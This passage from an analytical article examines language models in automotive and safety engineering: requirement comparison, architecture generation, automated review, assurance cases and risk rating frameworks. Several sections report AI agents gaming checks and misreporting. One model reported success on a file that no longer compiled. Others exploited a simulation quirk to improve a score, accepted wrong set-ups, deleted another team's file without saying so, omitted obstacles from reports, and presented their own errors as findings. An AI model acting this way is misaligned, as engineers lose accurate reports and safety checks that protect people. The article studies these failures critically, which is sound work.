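3. A model compares the texts. Engineers can have it look separately for particular kinds of change, such as "shall" becoming "may" or a different tolerance. For every change, it must supply word-for-word excerpts from both versions, or state that one version has no equivalent.

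The researchers calculated precision and recall against an answer key that engineers prepared for the matches in the second step. Qwen3:32B did significantly better working section by section than with the single prompt. Adding the matches proposed by two other models of similar size raised recall to 0.79.

A filter then removed doubtful matches. It scored how similar two texts were by their shared words, with more weight on rare words. For each new section, it compared the proposed match with old sections picked at random, and removed the match if 30% or more of the random sections were at least as similar to the new section. The filter raised precision to 0.87 and lowered recall slightly.

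Cheng and colleagues also describe sampling one model repeatedly with different random seeds and merging the answers. The recall of 0.79 comes from combining three different models, so it doesn't show what recall repeatedly sampling one model would achieve.

At that recall, the pipeline still misses about a fifth of the true matches. If it misses one in a real specification, a weakened requirement can look like a new one, and the engineers won't see what the old wording protected. Deleted sections may be a greater danger because the comparison starts from each section of the new version. The pipeline could overlook a section that the customer has removed entirely, unless a model happens to match it to something else.

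Comparing versions of a requirement can preserve an intent that the old version expressed. If the old emergency brake requirement covered people "entering" the lane and the new one covers people "in" it, the excerpts would show an engineer the difference. If neither version mentioned people at the kerb, the comparison would not show that they had been left out.

The next stage updates an architecture model in SysML v2, a machine-checkable text language for describing a system's parts and connections. The agent handles one changed requirement at a time, so engineers can trace a bad update to its cause. After each update, a compiler checks the syntax, and other programs look for faults such as two outputs feeding the same input. In one recurring failure, the model gpt-oss:120b reported success after the intermediate checks had passed, then replaced "::" with "." in the final file, which no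 longer compiled. The pipeline now keeps the last version that passed and restores it when this happens. Because the compiler checks only syntax, it would still accept "pedestrian in lane".

The pipeline creates tests by linking every variable in the specification to a port, state or attribute in the architecture model. For example, a new speed range for emergency braking becomes a condition on a named speed attribute, and the tests vary only the new limits. Engineers can trace each test to the change that prompted it. But the tests can vary only what the model represents. If the architecture has no attribute for a person on the kerb, the pipeline can't create a test that includes one.

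Cheng and colleagues illustrate the architecture and test stages with a simplified emergency brake but give no success rates for these stages. Parts of the toolchain are in industrial use, and the team reports that reviews of changed requirements have become substantially faster, but gives no figures.

In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, Petrovic and Knoll (2026) develop an emergency brake from requirements to code. They draw test scenarios from a United Nations regulation on emergency braking. Because the regulation isn't derived from the generated design, the tests can reveal conflicts between the two. Other parts of the chain are more vulnerable to error. A language model translates safety guidelines into rules for an automatic checker, so if the model mistranslates a guideline, the checker will enforce the wrong rule.

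Shuffling related sensor requirements also cut the rate of fully correct simulator set-ups on the first try from 0.80 to 0.10. In scenarios with pedestrians, where the model must time a walking person's path against the car's, it produced no fully correct set-up in up to ten tries. The missing test in the invented example is of this type. These tests used GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

### Criteria for an architecture model

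An architecture model has no test equivalent to running a program to see whether it works. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) points out that a generated model can have valid syntax and still be incomplete or unsupported, and that the same requirements may permit several reasonable designs.

*Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* (Marini and Krus, 2026) proposes three groups of checks. The first looks for syntax errors and duplicate names. The second looks for missing parts, missing connections and unconnected parts. The third checks that every output matches the input it feeds and that complete chains exist, for example from a sensor through a controller to an actuator.

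The researchers tried these criteria on a large drone that lifts people out of floods. Five models each drew the architecture four times, with more information in the prompt each time. The table shows how many of the 32 parts on their checklist were missing.

| Model | Question only | Role and rules added | Templates added | References added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
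| GPT-OSS 20B | 14 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

When given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted the fewest parts but drew the wrong kind of diagram, without the ports through which components connect. Adding a role and modelling rules made the three larger models omit more parts. Templates made the biggest difference to these models, but the templates contained sample code for the drone's subsystems, and the models may have copied some of the parts that the checklist counts from that sample code. Each combination also ran only once.

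Marini and Krus describe their method as evaluating compliance with intent, but they measure intent with their own checklist. One of the drone's key requirements is to limit downwash, the air its rotors push down onto people below. A model could include the hoist, the winch and all the other parts, connect them correctly, and still describe a drone that pushes a swimmer underwater. The emergency brake that ignores the kerb would also pass all three groups of checks, unless someone had put the missing signal on the checklist.

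### Errors passed between agents

In some systems, several agents work in sequence and each revises what the previous ones wrote. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors mostly shrank along such chains. In 500 runs, chains of two or three agents answered questions, with each agent receiving the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and used reference facts and a judge model to score each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported).

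In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims tracked from one agent to the next and weakened another 19.4%. They preserved errors in 21.3% of cases and made them worse in 7.3%.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. The average scores for the three models exactly match those for the three positions, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last. Llama may simply have made fewer unsupported claims. But some of the correction seems real, because in a further test with other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, which is worse than with Llama at the end but better than GPT-5.3's score when it went first.

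It also lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, and agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" about 15% of the claims. A missing detail does little harm in an encyclopedia article, but a line deleted from a set of requirements might be the one that covers children at the kerb.

The study's tasks don't resemble engineering, because they concern ten topics, including the Roman Empire, photosynthesis and black holes, for which reference facts exist. Engineers can't look up whether a requirement serves the purpose of a particular car. Every agent in the study also saw the original question, whereas an agent that writes tests may see only the architecture. The results give some reason to expect later agents to correct false statements about physics or standards, but little reason to expect them to notice a purpose that nobody passed on to them.

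### Passing the check and missing the purpose

Agents that can run simulations and tests can also lose design intent by changing a design until it passes a check, even if the change does not serve the check's purpose.

For example, in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. A balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, which strains the metal in the stent's bends and shortens the whole stent. The aim was to reduce the strain without increasing the shortening.

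In early trials, two of three answers made the stent longer, which reduces the shortening only as a percentage of its length. The original stent is 39 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. If a 41 mm stent also shortens by 1.33 mm, the percentage drops to 3.2%. The researchers therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

The model also received the same numbers and a score to improve, but no description of the part or of the score's purpose. It moved a connecting link away from a bend that the simulated supports loaded artificially. This avoided a quirk of the simulation but didn't reduce the strain, and the stent shortened 66% more.

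With fixed limits and a full description, GPT-6 Astra reduced the strain score by 32% within 15 simulations. The researchers ran an earlier design, with a 25% lower score, through a separate, more detailed simulation to check whether such gains were real. The redesign did improve on its main goal, with 14% less strain and 63% less damage at the most damaged spot. But it also had side effects that the score didn't measure. Squeezing the stent onto the balloon, a step that the simpler simulation left out, took about 16% more force, and the share of metal in which tiny voids begin to merge rose from 7.0% to 8.6%.

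Conventional software can go wrong in the same way. Tosca, an industrial shape-optimisation program, lowered its stress target on the stent by 39%, while strain built up in areas the target didn't cover. Starostina and colleagues note that an expert might have set it up better. But a language model has more freedom, because it can sometimes choose the check as well as the design. When six models had to set up a simulation of a simple bar themselves, the weakest accepted set-ups that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success.

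An agent that is allowed to edit requirements has even more ways to resolve a failed test. If the emergency brake fails a kerb test, the agent could improve the detector, or it could add "in the vehicle's lane" to the requirement and remove the test. Either change would make the documents consistent again.

How often current agents take such shortcuts depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

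A model that rarely cheats may still write an incomplete report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent can't open the hazard table, writes a test plan without it and doesn't say so, the next agent may treat the plan as complete. Neither Gray Swan nor OpenAI tested models on engineering design, so their results show that current models can behave this way but not how often they do when designing a brake.

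## Why reviewers and automatic checkers miss these errors

Before other engineers build on a generated requirement, a colleague, an ordinary program or another language model can review it. The reviewer can miss a real defect or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound item. If a reviewer misses the fault in "pedestrian in the vehicle's lane", the car may hit a child who runs out from the pavement. False alarms waste time, and too many of them may lead engineers to stop reading the flags.

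Compilers and coverage tools can't detect that a requirement doesn't fit the system's purpose, but a language model can at least read a description of that purpose and compare each requirement with it. Shefa and colleagues measured how well ten models do this.

### Ten models and thirteen requirements

The researchers drew 13 requirements at random from a NASA design challenge for a robotic arm that moves a weight between set positions on the International Space Station. Independent developers had already produced successful designs from the challenge's requirements, so the set was realistic and reasonably good. Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, judged every requirement in nine categories: seven INCOSE quality criteria, "no issues" and "unsure of category". They marked about 30 of the 117 requirement-category pairs as defects, including at least one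 for every requirement.

Five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models then judged the same cells, 100 times each. In every run, the model received the requirements, a description of the project, and an account and a picture of how the arm would be used. The table gives the medians for seven of the models.

| Model | Release | Defects found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
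| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 11% |

The other three, all older Claude models, found 3% to 13% of the defects. No model had both a 47% detection rate and an 11% false alarm rate, although the abstract attributes both figures to the best Anthropic model.

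The scoring probably explains why GPT-4o has a 15% false alarm rate despite finding almost nothing. Every requirement had a defect, so each "no issues" verdict counts as a false alarm, although in a project it would have the effect of a miss. A model that approved all 13 requirements would have 13 false alarms in 87 sound cells, which is 15%.

### What a flag is worth

In a typical run, Opus 4.7 found about 10 of the 30 defects. It also flagged about 10 sound cells, so about half of its flags were wrong. It classified 74% of the cells correctly, but a checker that flagged nothing would have done equally well, because 87 of the 117 cells are sound.

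The absence of a flag is even less informative than a flag. Of the 97 cells the model left unflagged, 20 (21%) contained a defect, compared with 26% of all cells before the review. An engineer who treats unflagged cells as checked is therefore relying on a drop of only five percentage points in the defect rate.

GPT-5 found about 14 defects and raised about 21 false alarms, which is four more defects and 11 more false alarms than Opus 4.7. If an engineer needed ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm (an invented figure), the extra 11 would take nearly two hours. That time would be well spent if one of the four extra defects could injure somebody, but not if all four were matters of style. Shefa and colleagues scored every defect equally, so we can't tell from their results which of the two models is better for a safety-relevant project.

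The value of a flag also depends on the quality of the draft. Suppose that better drafting models reduce the share of defective cells from 26% to 5%, while the checker still finds 33% of defects and flags 11% of sound cells. The probability that a flag is right is then

0.05 × 0.33 / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.11) ≈ 0.14

Only about one flag in seven would point to a real defect. An engineer who has dismissed six false alarms in a row may well dismiss the seventh flag too, so a checker that was tolerable on poor drafts can become useless as the drafts improve.

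### Which defects the model missed

Shefa and colleagues conclude that models almost always miss defects of correctness and necessity. The number of defects of each kind behind this conclusion can be worked out from the published rates. For correctness, the detection rate was either zero or 0.11, which is one in nine, and the typical accuracy of 0.38 is 5 out of 13. Both figures fit nine defective requirements and four sound ones. For necessity, the model typically left 0.83 of the sound requirements unflagged, which is 10 out of 12, so only one of the 13 was defective. The same method gives the other counts in this table, which shows Opus 4.7's averages over its 100 runs.

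| Criterion | Defects | Found | Sound requirements | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 10 | 44% | 3 | 45% |
| Correct | 9 | 9% | 4 | 0% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 57% | 9 | 30% |
| Complete | 2 | 41% | 11 | 13% |
| Singular | 2 | 29% | 11 | 17% |
| Appropriate | 2 | 29% | 11 | about 0% |
| Necessary | 1 | 0% | 12 | 14% |

The claim about necessity therefore rests on a single defect that Opus 4.7 missed 100 times. This is strong evidence about that defect but very weak evidence about unnecessary requirements in general. A model that always recognised half of all such requirements, and never the other half, would have had a 50% chance of the same result. Opus 4.7 did raise this objection to other requirements, calling two of the 12 necessary ones unnecessary in a typical run.

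The claim about correctness is firmer because Opus 4.7 never found more than one of the nine defects in any run. Surprisingly, though, the experts judged nine of the 13 requirements incorrect even though other teams had built successful designs from that set. The three evaluators may have agreed in discussion on a strict reading of correctness that the prompt's one-sentence definition didn't convey. The scoring also penalizes mislabeling, so a model that noticed that a requirement misrepresented the need but filed the problem under "complete" would get a miss and a false alarm.

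The wording of the prompt is another possible but unlikely cause. The model had to mark a criterion when a requirement violated it, but the prompt defined each criterion in positive terms, so the model might have marked "correct" to mean that a requirement was correct. It would then probably have marked "correct" for the four correct requirements, which it never did.

On the Conforming criterion, the model flagged sound and defective requirements at almost the same rate on average. Shefa and colleagues count this result among the more encouraging ones for missed defects, and 71% of the model's flags were right in the median run. But ten of the 13 requirements had this defect, so random flags would have been right 77% of the time. The model had to judge whether each requirement followed an approved pattern and style guide without being given one, so it had little basis for its answers.

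Opus 4.7 did best at finding ambiguity. A reader can often tell that a sentence is ambiguous from the sentence alone, but has to compare it with the need behind it to judge whether it is correct. The gap between 57% and 9% supports the idea that defects of wording need different checks from defects of purpose, although it is based on only 13 defects.

### Poorer requirements and newer models

The researchers repeated the test with 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Trainee engineers with no education in systems engineering had written them in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the defects, and 97% of its flags were correct, compared with 39% in the NASA set.

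Part of this improvement arose because the second set had more defects to find. GPT-5's published rates imply that more than half of the cells in that set were defective. If the model had kept its error rates from the NASA set, about 73% of its flags would have been right. But its false alarm rate also fell from 24% to 3%, so it did judge the poor requirements better. Shefa and colleagues suggest that these defects were more obvious. Opus 4.7 improved much less, with its detection rate rising from 33% to 35%.

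They also varied the temperature of GPT-5.4, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word fragment is. The median detection rate stayed between 32% and 40%, with no clear trend. Even at a temperature of zero, which many users expect to produce the same answer every time, single runs found between 20% and 50% of the defects. A company that runs the review only once can't tell where in that range its result falls.

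Shefa and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because the prompt was plain, with no solved examples, no extra documents and only a sentence on each criterion. They also call the test conservative because the arm is simpler than an aircraft or a car, on which models would probably do worse. A better prompt could improve performance and a more complex product could reduce it, so the figures are neither a lower nor an upper bound for a well-designed checker on a real product.

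The newest models in the test date from April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which solve hard mechanics problems almost without error. They may also be better at judging requirements, but a later release date alone is weak evidence of that. GPT-5 found more defects than the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A company would have to test a new model on the company's own requirements, using ones with known defects.

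### Why a second check adds less than it should

If one run misses two thirds of the defects, running the checker again looks like a cheap remedy. How much it helps depends on whether the second run misses the same defects. Let *m* be the share of defects that each run misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The share that both runs miss is

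*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Two runs that each miss 2/3 of the defects (*m* = 2/3) together find about 17 of 30 if their misses are independent, because the chance that both miss a given defect is 4/9. If both runs miss the same defects, together they find only 10, the same as one run.

A correlation of 0.5 between runs would arise if, for example, the model never found 15 of the defects and had a two-thirds chance of finding each of the other 15 (these numbers are invented). One run would then find 10 on average, as Opus 4.7 did, and two runs together would find about 13. Ten runs would find practically all of the 15 that the model can find and none of the rest, whereas ten independent runs with the same average would find between 29 and 30. If each run also raised 10 false alarms, independently of the other runs, two runs would raise about 19. A second run would therefore find about three more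 defects but nearly double the false alarms the engineer has to dismiss.

The correctness results suggest that real misses are strongly correlated. Opus 4.7 found an average of 9% of the nine correctness defects per run. If each defect had had an independent 9% chance of being found in every run, about 19 of the 100 runs would have found two or more, but none did. The model probably found the same defect repeatedly and missed the other eight every time. If so, running it more times would not uncover the rest.

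A model from another company may miss different errors, which would make the two models' errors less correlated. But if neither model receives the need behind the requirement, both will probably fail to notice if the requirement misrepresents that need. For the emergency brake, a second checker that receives only "pedestrian in the vehicle's lane" has no more information than the first to indicate that the kerb matters. Shefa and colleagues warn that systems built from several such checkers may compound the weaknesses of each.

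### Models as judges of their own work

A model that reviews its own draft may also miss its own errors. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025), a set of slides for systems engineers, reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judgement drops more when they are wrong, which is when a review is supposed to help. A model that writes a requirement for a tailgate to stop at 150 N will probably still accept that figure when it checks the requirement.

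More capable models may still show self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. A judge that can't solve a problem may also accept any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it, and this would look like self-preference if the answer was its own. Some experiments don't find the bias. For an engineering project, telling self-preference from lack of knowledge matters mainly because the remedies differ. Feng found that altering the text so that the judge is less likely to recognise it as its own can improve the judgement, though only some alterations work. These alterations wouldn't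 help a judge that lacks the knowledge to see the fault.

Recent models still misread their own mistakes in practical work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's everyday work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent testing a brake controller could make the same kind of mistake by ending each simulation too early and reporting that the controller never stops the car. A second check based on that report would look for the fault in the controller instead of the test.

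Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in Epoch AI's next round met its standard for employees either. The models can still be useful as checkers, since a checker only has to find faults that others overlook, but somebody still has to check their work, including their reviews.

### The engineer as the last check

Companies usually give the job of reviewing to an engineer. Much of the work is reading long documents, and length alone can make a review shallow. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or meets some other goal. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers first have to extract the argument,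 and the effort can lead them to check the presentation instead of the content. They also usually know less about the system than its developers, who may leave out what seems obvious to them.

Generated documents make this worse because they are usually well presented, so such a reviewer finds little to object to. That may be why the engineer who supervised the hazard analysis by Abbaspour and colleagues did not catch the safety goal requiring a two-second warning before emergency braking.

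Engineers may also check a document less carefully because a model has already checked it. This is a form of overreliance, which means accepting an output with less scrutiny than it needs, and it can cancel the benefit of a checker. As an example with invented detection rates, suppose an engineer working alone finds 21 of the 30 defects in the NASA set, or 70%. If the engineer confirms the 10 defects that Opus 4.7 flagged and still finds 70% of the other 20, the total rises to 24. But if the engineer reads the unflagged parts faster and finds only half of the defects there, the total is 20, which is worse than without the model. The model helps only if the engineer finds more than 55% of the defects it missed.

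Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the 10 defects the model flagged are no easier to find than the rest. If the engineer would have found all 10 anyway, 11 of the 21 came from the other 20 defects. The flags then add nothing, and any loss of care by the engineer makes the result worse. The model helps most if it finds defects that engineers overlook, so a company that tests a checker should count those separately.

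How much care engineers lose is uncertain. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, point out that supervising a model's work is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. They fear that automation will make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to cut short. To write a hazard analysis, an engineer has to imagine the car on the hill, at the crossing and in the car park, but an engineer approving one can read 50 plausible rows without imagining any of these situations. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on how well people supervise models and on the combined performance of engineer and model, which determines whether the product is safe.

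### NASA's search for evidence

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center began their study after hearing growing enthusiasm for language models in certification, including a suggestion that models could generate the documentation for certifying aircraft. An error in that documentation may not change the aircraft itself, but it can lead a regulator to approve an aircraft that should not fly.

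They found 14 works that proposed such uses, some of which proposed more than one. Seven proposed that models write all or part of an argument. Six proposed that models suggest defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument or its conclusion), and four proposed that they translate parts of an argument into formal logic or a similar notation. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the idea worked.

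In four studies, researchers tested a model on the notation for assurance arguments, with questions such as how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, so a model can score well by recalling them. Knowing the notation is also only a small part of the job, and a model that knows it may still be unable to judge whether an argument is sound.

Six works compared a model's output with an argument or list of defeaters written by people. In one, a model received 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and reportedly fully identified more than half of the known defeaters. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in such tests were published before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have reproduced material from their training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what aviation standards require. Graydon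 and Lehman add that the right number of defeaters is unclear.

Such comparisons are also a questionable measure of safety. If a model identifies a real weakness that the human authors overlooked, it gets no credit. If it matches nine trivial defeaters but misses the tenth, which could cause an accident, it scores 90%. Other studies compared several models or prompts with one another, but they also scored outputs by how well they matched a human baseline.

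Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies so far had not shown that the idea works, and that tools of this kind remain experimental. They also question what models should be compared with. Most authors compared them with people working unaided, but a printed checklist of common defeaters might help those people just as much, at little cost and without adding made-up content. They argue that the thinking is the hard part of an assurance argument, so automating the typing may save too little to justify a risk to safety.

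One of their examples is Google's AI summary for a search on safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The summary treated it as personal protective equipment, giving a serviceable outline of a safety case and then recommending masks and gloves. Anyone would notice that the masks and gloves were wrong, but the outline alone could have passed for a correct answer.

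Graydon and Lehman's conclusion is sound, but it has limits. The 14 works found by May 2025 didn't demonstrate a benefit, which doesn't prove that the method fails, and the models in those works are now old. Graydon and Lehman also describe language models as "bullshit" generators in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that they produce text without regard for its truth. They therefore expect models to have trouble with unusual cases. This expectation rests on a theory about models and is hard to reconcile with later models that solve difficult problems in mechanics. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because people who want to rely on a tool in safety work have to show that it is good enough, however it works internally.

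### Replies to the NASA study

In a direct response to the study, Parasoft argues that models are useful for drafting safety documents automatically, as long as engineers constrain them to verifiable sources. Parasoft sells software testing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The constraint would prevent many invented facts. But a hazard that nobody tested, such as the child at the kerb, can still be missing from an argument in which every claim is backed by a genuine test report. The constraint also doesn't address how well people check the result, which Graydon and Lehman consider the most important question.

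In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, the assurance specialist Robin Bloomfield (2025) asks whether AI would do any better, and treats the question as open. He notes that people sometimes produce a good case because they struggled with it, and sometimes despite the struggle. A model that removes tedious formatting would help with the second kind of struggle. If it removes the effort through which engineers come to understand their own system, the document may look the same even though the engineers know less.

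Bloomfield also expects the burden of proof to shift. For now, engineers should justify using AI, but in future they may have to justify not using it. Graydon and Lehman could accept this in principle, since they ask for a tool to be at least as effective as the alternatives. They and Bloomfield disagree about how soon the shift will happen and what evidence should justify it. In his own slides, Bloomfield asks why he preferred the "worse" of the safety reports he was considering. If an expert can prefer the worse report, asking experts which document they like better is a poor way to test a model.

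Yu and colleagues reversed the roles, having models review the assurance case and people correct the review. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put these in prompts for four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too generic to help the developers. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a coherent, informative review can still miss an important fault. Because the scores don't measure what share of an argument's faults a model finds, they can't be compared with the 33% and 47% of Shefa and colleagues.

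## Rating the severity of a wrong output

Engineers can't check every generated sentence equally closely, so they have to estimate which wrong outputs would do the most damage, such as an error in the condition for a tailgate to release a child's arm, and spend their time on those. The LLM Risk Assessment Framework (LRF) of Otten and colleagues supports this by rating uses of language models. Two older schemes also apply in part: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which scores individual failures, and the rules in ISO 26262 for software tools. The three schemes lead to different answers on whether a misaligned output is more severe than one that is simply incorrect.

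### Autonomy and impact in the LRF

The LRF rates a use of a model, such as drafting requirements, before the model produces any output. One of its two scales is autonomy. Otten and colleagues based this scale on the SAE levels of driving automation, in which responsibility passes step by step from the driver to the car. The tailgate examples in this table are invented.

| Autonomy level | How the work is divided | Tailgate example |
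|---|---|---|
| 0 Assisted | The model improves what the engineer supplies | It tidies the wording of a requirement |
| 1 Guided | The model suggests, and the engineer approves each suggestion | It proposes a force limit |
| 2 Supervised | The model does a defined task alone while people monitor it | It writes the whole requirement set |
| 3 Fully automated | Nobody checks the output before use | Its requirements go straight to the supplier |

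The other scale is impact. An output has low impact if its consequences are minimal or reversible. It has medium impact if it affects the system indirectly, so that a mistake can spread into later steps and affect cost, performance, safety or quality. It has high impact if it directly affects the design or behaviour of the system, or involves sensitive or compliance-relevant data. A failure here can have severe consequences for safety, reliability or compliance.

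Autonomy and impact together give one of four risk classes, and the class determines how much control the use needs.

| Risk | Typical uses | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Documentation support, retrieval | Normal quality management and a plausibility check by a person |
| Low | Summaries, consistency checks, design review assistants | Continuous monitoring, and explanations of the output |
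| Medium | Drafting requirements, design proposals and test cases | Explicit validation before deployment, and a person who confirms correctness and traceability |
| High | Outputs that directly affect configurations, control logic or verification results | Comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms, and assurance similar to a safety case |

Otten and colleagues stress that the risk comes from how a model is used, not from the model. The same model can pose a minimal risk when it searches for an old report and a high risk when it writes control logic.

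They also relate the LRF to the three ratings that carmakers use for hazards. Impact corresponds to severity. Autonomy corresponds to controllability because it reflects how far a person can intervene. Exposure becomes the frequency or scale of use across people and processes.

The comparison is helpful but inexact. The LRF's matrix has no axis for exposure, so exposure doesn't change the risk class. If 1% of generated requirements miss their purpose (an invented rate), a team that generates 20 will probably have no such requirements and a company that generates 20,000 will have about 200, but both get the same class. Severity in ISO 26262 also covers only injuries, whereas a financial loss can be enough for high impact in the LRF. An engineer who copies a "high" rating from one scheme into the other could therefore treat a fine as equivalent to a death.

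### What approval doesn't cover

In one of Otten and colleagues' two examples, people with little legal training describe a situation, and a model decides whether a certain law applies. Nobody validates the answer, so autonomy is at level 3. If the model fails to recognise that the law applies, the company may break it and lose money or damage its reputation, so the impact is high. The result is high risk. Otten and colleagues suggest that a legal expert may have to verify the answers before anyone acts on them.

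The other example is a model that checks whether requirements are complete, consistent and clear, flags problems and proposes new wording. The user must approve every change, so its autonomy is level 1. The impact is medium because a changed requirement can affect later decisions. Under the LRF, this use is low risk, and Otten and colleagues explain that the user's control ensures that "potential deviations are detected immediately".

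That is true only of deviations in what the model proposes. If the checker suggests changing 150 N to 1,500 N, the engineer can reject the change. But if the checker finds nothing wrong with "When the closing force reaches 150 N, the tailgate shall stop", the engineer has nothing to approve or reject. This is likely, since the sentence is clear and agrees with the vehicle specification. Even the best checker in the NASA test by Shefa and colleagues typically missed more than half of the defects.

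The danger in the legal example is this kind of failure, where the model overlooks a law and users lack the expertise to notice. An engineer who reviews the tailgate requirement without any record of why the force limit exists is in much the same position. If nobody else reads the requirements that the checker leaves unflagged, the company is relying on those results without supervision, as at level 3. The LRF's description of medium risk, "medium to high autonomy and moderate to high impact", would then fit better than low risk.

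The original rating is defensible if an engineer reads every requirement anyway. A miss then leaves the project no worse off than before, unless the engineer reads less carefully because the checker exists. The right class therefore depends on whether the checker adds to a review or replaces part of it, which the LRF doesn't cover.

The comparison between autonomy and controllability has the same weakness. A driver whose car pushes forward at a crossing feels it and can brake, but an engineer may have full authority to change a requirement and no sign that it needs changing.

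Thomas and Wagner's IAO taxonomy classifies uses of language models by impact, autonomy and the observability of the artifacts that the models produce. If observability means how easily a person can see that an artifact is wrong, it could separate cases that the LRF puts together. A generated architecture file that won't compile has high observability, because the compiler reports the error at once. A well-written requirement that defeats its own purpose has low observability, even if an engineer approves every word. Thomas and Wagner consider both over-reliance on these tools and unwarranted rejection of them to be risks, so low observability is presumably a reason to improve the checks rather than ban the tools.

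### Scoring detection separately

FMEA has included a rating of this kind for decades, in its detection score. Its three scores, severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), each run from 1 to 10. A high detection score is bad, because it means that the existing checks will probably miss the failure. Traditionally, engineers multiply the scores to get the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

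The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

Engineers normally apply FMEA to a product or a manufacturing process. To apply it to a language model, they can treat drafting as the process and a wrong output as the failure. The occurrence rating then measures how often the model writes a wrong output, not how many cars have the fault, because every tailgate built to a wrong requirement will have it.

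Suppose, for example, that each of the three tailgate outputs could injure a child (S = 8) and that the model rarely writes any of them (O = 3). *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, an older reference card, defines a detection score of 2 as a very high chance that the existing checks will find the problem, 5 as a moderate chance and 8 as a remote one. A reviewer who compares the limit of 1,500 N with the specification will almost certainly notice the error, so that output gets a 2. Someone has to open the irrelevant standard to see that it doesn't support the limit of 150 N, so that output gets a 5. The rule that stops the tailgate gets an 8, because it agrees with the specification and will pass the tests derived from it.

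| Output | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: limit of 1,500 N | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| Misleading: 150 N, with an irrelevant standard | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| Misaligned: stop at 150 N | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The misaligned rule scores four times as high as the incorrect limit only because its detection score is higher. The detection score depends on the project's checks as much as on the output. If the team stops comparing numbers with the specification, the detection score for the 1,500 N limit might rise from 2 to 8, which would raise its RPN to 192 as well.

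The other two scores, occurrence and severity, are too low. On the reference card, an occurrence of 3 means one failure in 2,000, and a language model may well misread a purpose much more often than that. A severity of 8 means that the product no longer works, while failures that affect safe operation of the vehicle rank 9 or 10. The newer handbook, from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, is stricter for manufacturing processes. AIAG (2020) corrected it by removing long-term health and safety risks to workers from rank 8 and assigning every such risk a 10. If a trapped child also counts as 10, the three RPNs become 60, 150 and 240.

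### Why multiplying the scores misleads

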